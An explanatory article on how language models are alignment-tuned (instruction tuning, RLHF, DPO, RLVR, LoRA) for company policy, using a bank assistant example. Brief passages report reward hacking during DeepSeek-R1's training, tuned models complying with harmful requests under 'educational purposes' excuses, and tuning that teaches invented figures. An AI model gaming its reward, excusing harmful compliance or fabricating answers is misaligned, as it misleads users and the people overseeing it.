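# Alignment tuning of language models: instruction tuning, RLHF and the encoding of company policy

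## The stages of training and where alignment tuning comes

Alignment tuning is the part of training that shapes how a language model behaves, including whether it answers the question, how it phrases the answer, and what it declines to do. It comes after pretraining, in which a developer trains the model to predict text. It uses example answers and judgements about which of several answers is better. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all tune their models in this way before release, and an organization that deploys a model can tune it further to follow the organization's own rules.

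Suppose a retail bank wants an assistant on its website and has a company policy, a set of written rules on what the assistant must, may and must not do. Its rules include that the assistant must state product terms as the bank has published them and may not recommend investments. The bank could write these rules into a system prompt (the instructions that a deploying organization places before every conversation) or train the model on them. Either way, it will probably start from a model that has already gone through several stages of training, and those stages determine how much work is left.

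### What a base model does with a question

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any run of tokens it gives a probability to each token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In pretraining, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code, and adjusts its weights (the numbers inside it) so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. To produce text, the software draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model.

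Nothing in that procedure singles out answering as the right response to a question. Suppose a bank customer types, "What does it cost to close a fixed-term account early?" A base model continues the text in a way that would be likely on the web, where such questions often appear in lists. So it may add more questions, such as "Can I withdraw part of the balance?" and "How long does a transfer take?" It may also produce an answer that is plausible as web text but gives another bank's penalty.

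*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, starts from the mismatch between predicting the next token of a web page and following a user's instructions. GPT-3, the base model, could answer questions about code if the user prompted it carefully, but it did not usually follow a plain instruction to do so. Customers had apparently adapted to this, and they so rarely sent GPT-3 prompts written as instructions that OpenAI had to ask its contractors to write the first batch.

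Many base models of 2026 have also gone through midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that continues text prediction on selected documents. In *Olmo 3*, the report on a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe deliberately putting instructions and worked reasoning into this stage to prepare for later ones. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a December lecture, Olmo 3 developer Lambert (2026) doubts whether a "true base model" with almost no step-by-step reasoning still exists. A recent base model might well answer the bank's customer, but it would have no reason to prefer the bank's published terms to any others.

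### The methods that follow pretraining

Post-training is all training after pretraining, whether for behaviour or ability. Alignment tuning is the part that shapes behaviour, and it consists of instruction tuning and preference tuning.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, trains a model to imitate example answers. The developer collects prompts, pairs each with a good answer, and trains the model to predict that answer token by token. For the bank, one example would pair the question about early closure with a reply that gives the published penalty.

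In preference tuning, a person, or another model acting as judge, compares two or more answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. For example, one answer might give only the penalty, while another also says the customer's money would do better in a share fund. The bank's annotator marks the first. Comparing answers is convenient when a good answer is hard to write but easy to recognize.

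In the classic form of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses the comparisons to train a separate reward model. This model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people would probably prefer. In the reinforcement learning step, the main model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the main model close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the main model from the start of this step. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler method that trains the main model directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model or sampling new answers.

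Some answers can be checked automatically, without a reward model. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, called training with such checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). The model receives a fixed reward if its answer passes the check and nothing if it fails. The check can be a known answer to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a piece of code. A program could also check whether the penalty in the bank assistant's reply matches the published table. It is much harder for a program to check whether a friendly remark about share funds amounts to a recommendation, so developers still need judgements for rules like that.

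### How the recipe changed

OpenAI tuned InstructGPT in three steps. First, 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning. They then ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used those rankings to train a reward model. Finally, reinforcement learning against the reward model used another 31,000 prompts, without human labels. The contractors preferred the resulting model to GPT-3 by a wide margin. Because preference tuning was small and came last, alignment is commonly seen as a light final polish.

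Developers first extended this process by repeating it. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), Meta put Llama 2 (2023) through several rounds of RLHF, with one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety. Llama 3 (2024) went through six rounds, without reinforcement learning. Meta trained it with instruction tuning and DPO, and used the reward model only to select the best of several sampled answers.

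Tülu 3, also from 2024, matters because its developers published all of its data, code and intermediate models. Starting from Llama 3.1 base models, Lambert and colleagues used 939,344 prompts for instruction tuning, about seventy times as many as OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. They followed this with DPO on 354,192 preference pairs and then RLVR on 29,946 prompts, so preference tuning was no longer the final stage. About half of the RLVR prompts were mathematics problems, and the rest carried constraints that a program can verify, such as an exact number of paragraphs. Other language models, rather than people, wrote much of the new material and judged the preference pairs.

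In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek gave reinforcement learning a central role in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) first describes an experiment, R1-Zero, that skipped instruction tuning and ran reinforcement learning directly on a base model, rewarding correct answers and the right format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions.

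R1 itself therefore took a longer route:

1. instruction tuning on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning;
2. reinforcement learning on reasoning problems;
3. a second instruction tuning on 804,745 examples, most of them correct answers sampled from the model that step 2 had produced;
4. a final round of reinforcement learning that mixed automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

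Preference tuning came last in R1's training. DeepSeek used the reward models that stood in for human preferences only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. It kept this phase short because longer training against them led to reward hacking, in which a model's score rises while its real performance falls.

In 2026, developers often train several specialist models, for example one for mathematics and one for coding, and then merge them by distillation, which means training one model to match the output of another. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which Xiaomi introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026, the final model writes its own answer to a prompt. Training then moves its probabilities at each token towards those of the specialist for that subject. Lambert and Timbers say the method spread mainly because reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and computer tasks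 in a single run eventually improves one ability at the expense of another, and because separate teams can build specialists in parallel. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each draw on more than ten teachers, and Kimi K3 on nine. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 did not use this method and stayed closer to R1's recipe.

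This history relies on what developers have published. The makers of the leading closed models have not released full details of their post-training, so outsiders must mostly infer how much preference tuning those models get, and when.

### How large each stage is

Olmo 3 gives the clearest view of proportions, because Ettinger and colleagues report both the data and the calendar time. These are the figures for the reasoning version with 32 billion parameters, Olmo 3 Think:

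| Stage | Material | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, code | 5.5 trillion tokens | about 44 days |
| Midtraining | Selected text, mathematics, code, instructions | 100 billion tokens, in each of two runs later merged | 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | 100 billion tokens | 1 day |
| Instruction tuning | Prompts with written-out reasoning and answers | 2.25 million examples | 2 days |
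| Preference tuning (DPO) | Pairs of answers | 200,000 pairs | 18 hours of runs, stretched over days by cluster faults |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with an automatic check or a model as judge | 104,869 prompts | 5 days |

Pretraining and its two extensions took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9. The team later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days to make Olmo 3.1 Think, but used only 224 processors, compared with 1,024 for most of pretraining. Pretraining still accounts for most of the cost for a developer of this kind.

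Instruction tuning and preference tuning, as labelled in the table, are called alignment methods, but here they mostly serve to improve the model's abilities. Around 72% of the instruction-tuning examples are mathematics, science or code, and under 4% come from the safety datasets. For each preference pair, the team took the preferred answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model of the same family, without anyone comparing the two. The team assumed that the contrast would teach better reasoning.

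The Olmo 3 team tested the order of the stages on a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters. After instruction tuning alone, the model averaged 70.1 on a set of ten tests. Adding reinforcement learning raised the average to 71.9, while adding preference tuning and then reinforcement learning instead raised it to 74.1. Each result comes from a single run, so the gaps are somewhat uncertain, but they are why preference tuning comes before reinforcement learning in Olmo 3.

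### Where the computing power goes

At the largest developers, post-training now uses more computing power than pretraining, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Lambert's December lecture reproduces figures from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, on the combined computing power of Anthropic and OpenAI. Pretraining fell from 67% of the total in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters, including the 7% and 55%, are estimates.

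Comparisons within single models support the same conclusion with more reliable, though still imperfect, numbers. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1 took about 5% as many processor-hours as the pretraining of its base model. For Beam, which Reflection AI released in October 2026, reinforcement learning took more than 1.7 times as many processor-hours as pretraining. For Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released a month later, it took about four times as many, but Lambert had to estimate the pretraining figure because the company published the duration and not the number of processors.

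Processor-hours also exaggerate the shift. Reinforcement learning's share would be smaller if measured in arithmetic operations, because the model must write every answer before anything can score it, and writing uses processors inefficiently. In Olmo 3's run, 20 machines wrote answers and 8 did the training, and the 8 training machines were idle three quarters of the time.

Most of this growth probably has little to do with preferences or company rules. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) cites Microsoft's measurements of how long one attempt at a training task lasts. The median was 2 minutes for instruction following and 93 minutes for software engineering, where a single attempt ran to 249 turns. Long tasks like these use up the computing power, so a developer can spend more than half its budget on post-training and only a very small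 part of that on alignment tuning.

The later stages can still change behaviour. During the extra 21 days of training that produced Olmo 3.1 Think, the prompts covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety set. The model's average on a group of safety tests still rose from 68.8 to 83.6, and its score on a test of chat quality fell from 74.2 to 69.1. If the bank tunes its assistant to keep to published terms and then trains it further for another purpose, it has to test both rules again on the final model.

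## Deciding whether the stage is needed

Whether an organization needs alignment tuning depends mostly on the model it starts with. A developer with a base model has only a text predictor. The developer of an open model such as Olmo 3 Think has already tuned it, and an organization that adopts it can tune it again because it has the weights. A customer of a hosted model sends requests to a supplier's servers and can tune the model only if the supplier offers that as a service. So the adopter and the hosted customer are deciding whether to further tune a model that someone else has already tuned.

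People who treat the stage as optional often mean only that second round. Red Hat, a software company that sells tuning tools, presents alignment tuning and retrieval as strategies that businesses using an off-the-shelf general-purpose model can apply "separately or together". (Retrieval means looking up relevant documents when a question arrives and adding them to the prompt.) Some researchers make the much stronger claim that a good base model needs very little tuning, or perhaps none.

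### The case that tuning adds little

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment tuning teaches it which format to use with users. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough. The team tuned the 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens, and did no preference tuning. They drew 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing dataset.

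Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had gone through RLHF. More examples of the same kind didn't seem to help. When the team made a smaller model's training set up to 16 times larger, ChatGPT rated the quality of its answers about the same.

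LIMA is still a tuned model, so this result helps show how much tuning a developer needs but is little evidence about whether a developer can skip it. The model was also weak in areas that matter to a bank. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. In live conversations it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the team added 30 example dialogues and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46. This improvement is good evidence for the hypothesis and a good argument for tuning.

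Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried dropping tuning altogether. They first measured how much it changes. They had a tuned model answer a question $q$ with tokens $o_1, o_2, \dots$ and then looked up how the base model ranked each token, given the same preceding text:

$$\eta_t=\text{rank of } o_t \text{ under } P_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid q,o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})$$

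For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the base and tuned models had the same most likely token at 77.7% of positions, and the tuned model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The tokens that differed most between the models mostly expressed style or refusal, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot".

These percentages probably make tuning look more superficial than it is, because at each position the base model is continuing text that the tuned model wrote. Once a reply begins "I cannot recommend", almost any model will continue it the same way, and the later tokens all count as unchanged. For the bank, one token near the start may decide whether the reply follows the rule. This is consistent with an experiment in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), where a few stylistic tokens were enough to push a base model into the narrow range of continuations typical of tuned models.

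Lin and colleagues then wrote URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token prompt containing a general description of a good assistant and three example questions and answers. They tested it on 1,000 instructions and had GPT-4 and ChatGPT score the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and safety. The Llama 2 7B base model averaged 2.90 with a plain template and 4.33 with URIAL, just below the 4.47 of Meta's tuned version. Two stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their developers' own tuned versions did.

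### What later tests changed

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) retested URIAL more widely, comparing nine base models using the URIAL prompt with their official tuned versions on MT-Bench. Each MT-Bench question has a follow-up, and a model grades both answers out of 10. The tuned version had the higher average in all nine pairs. The table shows some of these scores beside those from the original test, with the prompted base model first and the tuned model second in each cell.

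| Model | Original URIAL test (out of 5) | MT-Bench, first answer | MT-Bench, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 / 4.47 | 5.75 / 7.14 | 3.91 / 5.91 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 4.63 / 4.44 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 / 4.67 | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | not in the test | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | base model not in the test / 4.79 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 |

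The gap is widest on follow-up questions, partly because URIAL's examples contain none. Adding two-turn examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73. When Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the prompt one at a time, they found that the examples improved first answers but the written rules made no clear difference. MT-Bench measures general quality rather than how well a model follows rules, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a written policy in the prompt is enough to govern a base model.

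LIMA's evidence has a different weakness because it rests on people's preferences between answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%, but GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving as the team added more. This suggests that a model can learn a pleasant style from very little data, and that a judge can mistake that style for competence.

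Part of the dispute comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a quantity. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they ask how long the shortest program is that reaches the target with the model's help:

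$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The program $P$ may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, so LIMA and URIAL can be compared by its length. The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model makes this length small for many hard tasks. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper bound on it.

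A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the Olmo 3 32B base model to 72.2% on school mathematics. Without such a program, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. To reach its best possible scores, the 7B model needed about 5 million bits for mathematics and 25 million for following instructions. After post-training, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Some of that drop in program length may come from familiarity, since the post-training data included training material for both tests, but the pattern helps explain the earlier results. Pretraining supplies most of the ability, and post-training makes it easy to draw out. That ease is much of what a bank is paying for, since its customers won't write careful prompts.

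Base models do still win some comparisons:

- Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that base Llama 3 70B solved 51.67% of a set of clinical calculations and the tuned version 44.89%. A problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was right, and the base models used a different sampling method. A bank customer sees one attempt.
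- Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, scored 0.6836 with a base model on a task of listing facts, against 0.5681 with its tuned version. But *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a different kind of knowledge, of how things are distributed in real populations, and there the tuned models did as well or better in every family.
- *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found base models better at predicting human behaviour in almost every direct comparison. A bank that wanted to simulate how customers might react to a fee notice would have a reason to try one.

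None of these is a case for putting an untuned model in front of customers.

### What DeepSeek skipped

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known example of skipping instruction tuning. The company left the stage out because it suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model could find. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, reinforcement learning ran for 10,400 steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. A template told the model to put its reasoning in one marked block and its answer in another, and the reward gave equal weight to correctness and this format. Unlike LIMA, which learned its format from examples, R1-Zero therefore learned its format from a reward.

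DeepSeek added instruction tuning back for R1 itself. It also trained one reward model on 66,000 preference pairs and another on 106,000 answers labeled safe or unsafe.

Two smaller studies suggest that a model may need little instruction tuning if reinforcement learning follows. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), examples that taught only the output format were enough to prepare a model with 1 billion parameters. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) compared starting from base models with starting from tuned ones. The tuned models learned faster but finished only about 2% ahead on average. Cutting back instruction tuning in this way requires a reward that captures the goal. The bank could write one for published penalties, but not easily for investment advice.

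### What to try first

A developer with a base model should start with a URIAL-style prompt. Writing one takes perhaps an afternoon and gives a baseline that any tuning has to beat. The prompt may be enough for simulation or research, but an assistant for the public needs tuning, given the results on follow-up questions and malicious requests. A bank with no special reason to own a base model should use the tuned release of the same model.

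With an open model that is already tuned, the bank should first write its policy into the system prompt and supply product terms by retrieval. Red Hat bases its advice on how often information changes, and penalties and interest rates change too often to train into the model. The bank then runs real customer questions, including long conversations, and sorts the failures. A wrong penalty usually calls for better retrieval. If the assistant still ends up recommending funds after several rewrites of the prompt, that is a behaviour failure and a reason to try tuning. The tuned model should then outperform the original model with the best prompt on questions that the bank didn't use to develop either.

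The tuned model should also be no worse in other respects, and there is a real risk that it will be. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that further supervised tuning of already tuned models changed their safety and how well users could control them. In the same study, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) left 47 of 60 measurements statistically equivalent to the starting model. The bank should also find out what behaviour the original developer trained into the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, whose censorship is partly in the weights, so removing outside filters would not remove all of it.

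A customer of a hosted model follows the same order with fewer options. If prompting and retrieval fail, the customer can try another hosted model, add a filter or buy the supplier's tuning service. Trying another model is usually cheapest because the test questions already exist. If none of this works, the remaining option is to move to an open model.

### What tuning costs

Expert time is likely to be the main cost of a small project. About 100 examples can set a format and 1,000 can make a passable assistant, but Zhou and colleagues name the mental effort of writing them as the main limit of their approach. A compliance officer who spent 15 minutes on each of 1,000 examples would need 250 hours. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers increasingly generate training data with open models. This saves writing time,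 but somebody at the bank still has to check the answers against the policy.

Computing is cheap at this scale. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token of training. LIMA's run went through its 750,000 tokens 15 times:

$$6\times(65\times10^{9})\times750{,}000\times15\approx4.4\times10^{18}\ \text{operations}$$

A processor sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would need about three hours. Memory is the tighter constraint, because a model of this size won't fit on one processor for full training. LoRA reduces the memory needed by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged, and QLoRA also compresses the original weights. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that QLoRA has not been proven to match full tuning at larger scales. At the other extreme, Lambert estimates that a leading model requires tens to hundreds of people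 and millions of dollars in data and computing.

The upkeep of a tuned model is easy to underestimate. When the bank changes a rule, it can edit a prompt in minutes, but updating a tuned model requires new examples, another training run and more tests. Moving to a newer model means repeating the tuning from the start.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

In the European Union, tuning can also bring legal duties. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission explained in July 2025 guidelines when a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider itself. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find or estimate the original figure,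 the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ if the Act classes the original model as posing systemic risk. For a model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, including any new training data.

The lowest of these thresholds is more than 7,000 times the size of a run like LIMA's. The bank would approach a threshold only if it ran reinforcement learning on someone else's model at roughly the scale of Reflection AI's Beam, where that stage used more processor-hours than pretraining.

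## Instruction tuning: training on example answers

If better prompts don't stop the assistant from recommending funds, the simplest training the bank can try is instruction tuning, which starts with a set of prompts and example answers.

### From a conversation to a training example

Lambert advises choosing prompts like those the model will receive in use, so the bank should start with real customer questions, including typing errors. An employee or another model then writes the answers.

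A model reads a conversation as one continuous run of tokens, so the software uses a chat template to wrap each message in special tokens that show who wrote it and where it starts and ends. The system turn holds the system prompt, the user turn holds the customer's message, and the assistant turn holds the reply. When the model is in use, the template finishes with a marker that opens the assistant turn, and the model writes until it produces the marker that ends that turn.

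A base model has to learn this format. In an exercise from Lambert's textbook, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model at first rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives concise answers and then stops. Templates differ between model families, so the bank should both train and run its model with the template supplied with it.

### The loss and one training step

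The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that only the assistant's tokens count. Let $x_1,\dots,x_T$ be the tokens of the formatted conversation, and let $m_t$ be 1 if token $t$ belongs to an answer and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\,\ln p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t}$$

The model still reads the customer's question, but training doesn't teach it to write such questions. In a longer conversation, the developer can train the model on every assistant turn or only the last one. Training on only the last turn makes sense if the earlier replies come from real logs and contain mistakes.

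Suppose the answer is "The penalty is £40", with each word as one token:

| Token | Probability before the step | Loss, $-\ln p$ | Upward push on its score, $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| penalty | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.2 |
| is | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| £40 | 0.4 | 0.916 | 0.6 |

The mean loss is 0.484. A training step changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The model gives every possible next token a score, which the software converts into a probability. The push on the correct token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is that token's probability, so tokens that the model already expects change little. After the step, the correct tokens' probabilities might be 0.55, 0.82, 0.91 and 0.47, for a mean loss of 0.411. The probabilities at each position add up to 1, so alternatives such as "£50" become less likely.

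In practice, each step averages over a batch of examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change, is typically 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining. For OLMo 2, it was $3\times10^{-4}$ in pretraining and $1\times10^{-5}$ in instruction tuning, which used batches of 256 prompts.

### Who should write the answers, and how many

Soon after ChatGPT's release, the best open datasets held human-written answers, sometimes only about 10,000. Lambert reports that large sets of model-written answers now work best on most tasks, and the open recipes of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 rely on them heavily. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems, using either human or model-written solutions to the same problems. The human solutions were short and of mixed quality, often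 with steps missing. The model-written ones came from a larger Qwen3 model and were kept only if their result was correct.

| Answers used in training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Human, mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Model-written, solution only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
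| Model-written, with reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 68.9% |

Training on the human answers made the model worse than no training at all, even at coding. The team filtered only the model-written answers, so the comparison between people and models wasn't fair, but it shows that careless examples can make a model worse. Models trained on the reasoning also complied with harmful requests more often, after writing excuses such as "for educational purposes".

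The effect of adding examples depends on their source. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on solutions from a strong or a weak teacher model. Four times as much training raised the best share of problems solved in at least one attempt from 55.0% to 66.6% with the strong teacher, but lowered it from 54.0% to 49.5% with the weak one. Training on solutions with wrong final answers improved reasoning about as much as training on correct ones, perhaps because the incorrect solutions came from harder problems. The bank can't rely on this result, because its answer has to state the penalty correctly.

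*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) provides the closest evidence to the bank's case. The researchers work at Baseten, a company that tunes models for customers, and used four real business tasks. For each training answer, a model wrote a draft, an evaluator explained what was wrong with it, and the model revised it until it passed. Tripling the examples from 5,000 to 15,000 lowered the loss on unseen examples by about 20% on a leasing task and 8% on a security task. Lambert says returns for a general assistant diminish quickly at around a million prompts.

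The mixture of tasks also matters. After eight passes over one of the four tasks, O'Neill and colleagues' models scored 0.05 to 0.44 lower on the other three, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the bank trains only on account questions, it should expect the assistant to get worse at summarizing a letter. Adding ordinary requests to the training set is a sensible precaution, but it leaves less room for account questions. Ren and colleagues found that training on coding examples instead of mathematics examples gave scores 12 points higher on coding and 6 points lower on competition mathematics.

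### How many passes over the data

The studies seem to disagree about repeating training examples. When O'Neill and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples, loss on unseen examples was lowest after about two passes and then rose. Scores on the trained task held up through eight passes, but scores fell on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. In the worst case reported, a customer-support model's IFEval score fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight, compared with 0.78 for the starting model.

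For long reasoning, however, Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeated training on a small set of examples worked better than a single pass over a larger set. At the same number of training steps, 32 passes over 1,600 examples gave 39% accuracy on mathematics and science questions, compared with 17% for one pass over 51,200 examples. Much of the difference arose because the single-pass models finished only 24% of their answers within the length limit, while the 32-pass models finished about 89%. Ren and colleagues saw scores dip early in training and then recover, so a test after one pass can be misleading.

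These results are compatible if a base model needs repetition to learn to finish a long chain of reasoning. The bank's answers are short, so two passes through the data is the better starting point, and new examples would help more than a third pass. The bank should decide when to stop training by testing the model on both the bank's own task and general instructions. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower loss went with better answers when they kept the model and method fixed, but not between model families.

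### Full training or LoRA

Full training changes every weight, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains only the small added matrices mentioned earlier. For an original matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, use

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. The constant $\alpha$ scales the addition. $B$ starts at zero, so at the outset the model behaves exactly as before. With $d=k=4096$ and $r=64$, the two small matrices hold 524,288 numbers, about 3% of the 16.8 million in $W_0$.

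On GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and one low-rank addition took up 35 megabytes. The bank could therefore keep an addition for each version of its policy and swap them. Alternatively, it could add $BA$ into $W_0$ permanently, so that answers take no longer to produce than with the original model.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that LoRA matched full training on small and medium instruction-tuning sets if developers applied it to all layers. Hu and colleagues had applied it only to the attention layers. LoRA fell behind when the data exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. O'Neill and colleagues measured a slightly lower loss for full training in all 72 of their comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median 98% of full training's improvement and did at least as well on judged answers.

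LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full training, about 10 times higher according to Thinking Machines and 33 times according to O'Neill and colleagues. A rate of $10^{-3}$ with $r=64$ and $\alpha=32$ worked for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so the bank can start there. LoRA may not protect the model's other abilities. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reported an advantage on programming and mathematics, but in O'Neill and colleagues' tests LoRA lost as much general instruction-following as full training did.

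### How it goes wrong

The worked example shows how tuning can teach a model to make things up. Training pushes hardest on "£40". If the pretraining data included the bank's price list, this makes a figure the model has already learned easier to recall. If not, nothing in the question indicates £40 rather than £35, so training can lower the loss only by memorizing this pair or by making the model more likely to state a definite figure whenever someone asks about a penalty. The model may then do the same for accounts that the examples never covered, where it has to invent the figure.

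The symptom is a fluent, exact answer with no source. The bank can test for it by asking the model about an account that doesn't exist. To prevent it, the bank can put the published terms in the training prompts, so that the model learns to copy them. It can also include examples where the terms are missing and the right answer is to say so.

A different problem with imitation is that a weak model can pick up a stronger model's manner without its ability. Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same reasoning examples. The 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, and its answers got shorter during training. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test, and its answers stayed long. Because judges can mistake style for competence, the bank should check whether the answers are correct.

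Example answers also show a model what to do, but not which mistakes to avoid. Suppose a customer asks where to put spare savings and the example reply lists the bank's savings accounts. Training makes that reply more likely, but it doesn't specifically make "Many customers choose our share fund" less likely, even though that is the sentence the bank most wants to rule out. As Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) point out in *RL's Razor*, reinforcement learning does make answers that score badly less likely.

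The model also gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, because in training it always continues the example's correct text. In use it continues its own text, and Jiang and colleagues note that errors can compound as that text becomes less like the examples. At the bank, this might result in a conversation that starts well and ends in a recommendation, which a test of single questions won't catch.

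### Does reinforcement learning generalize better?

In one task from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), a model followed written directions through city streets. Training used compass directions such as "north", and the test used "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy on the test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised tuning reduced it to 1.3%. The supervised model had apparently learned to match phrases to compass directions. Reinforcement learning still needed some supervised tuning first to make the output format stable.

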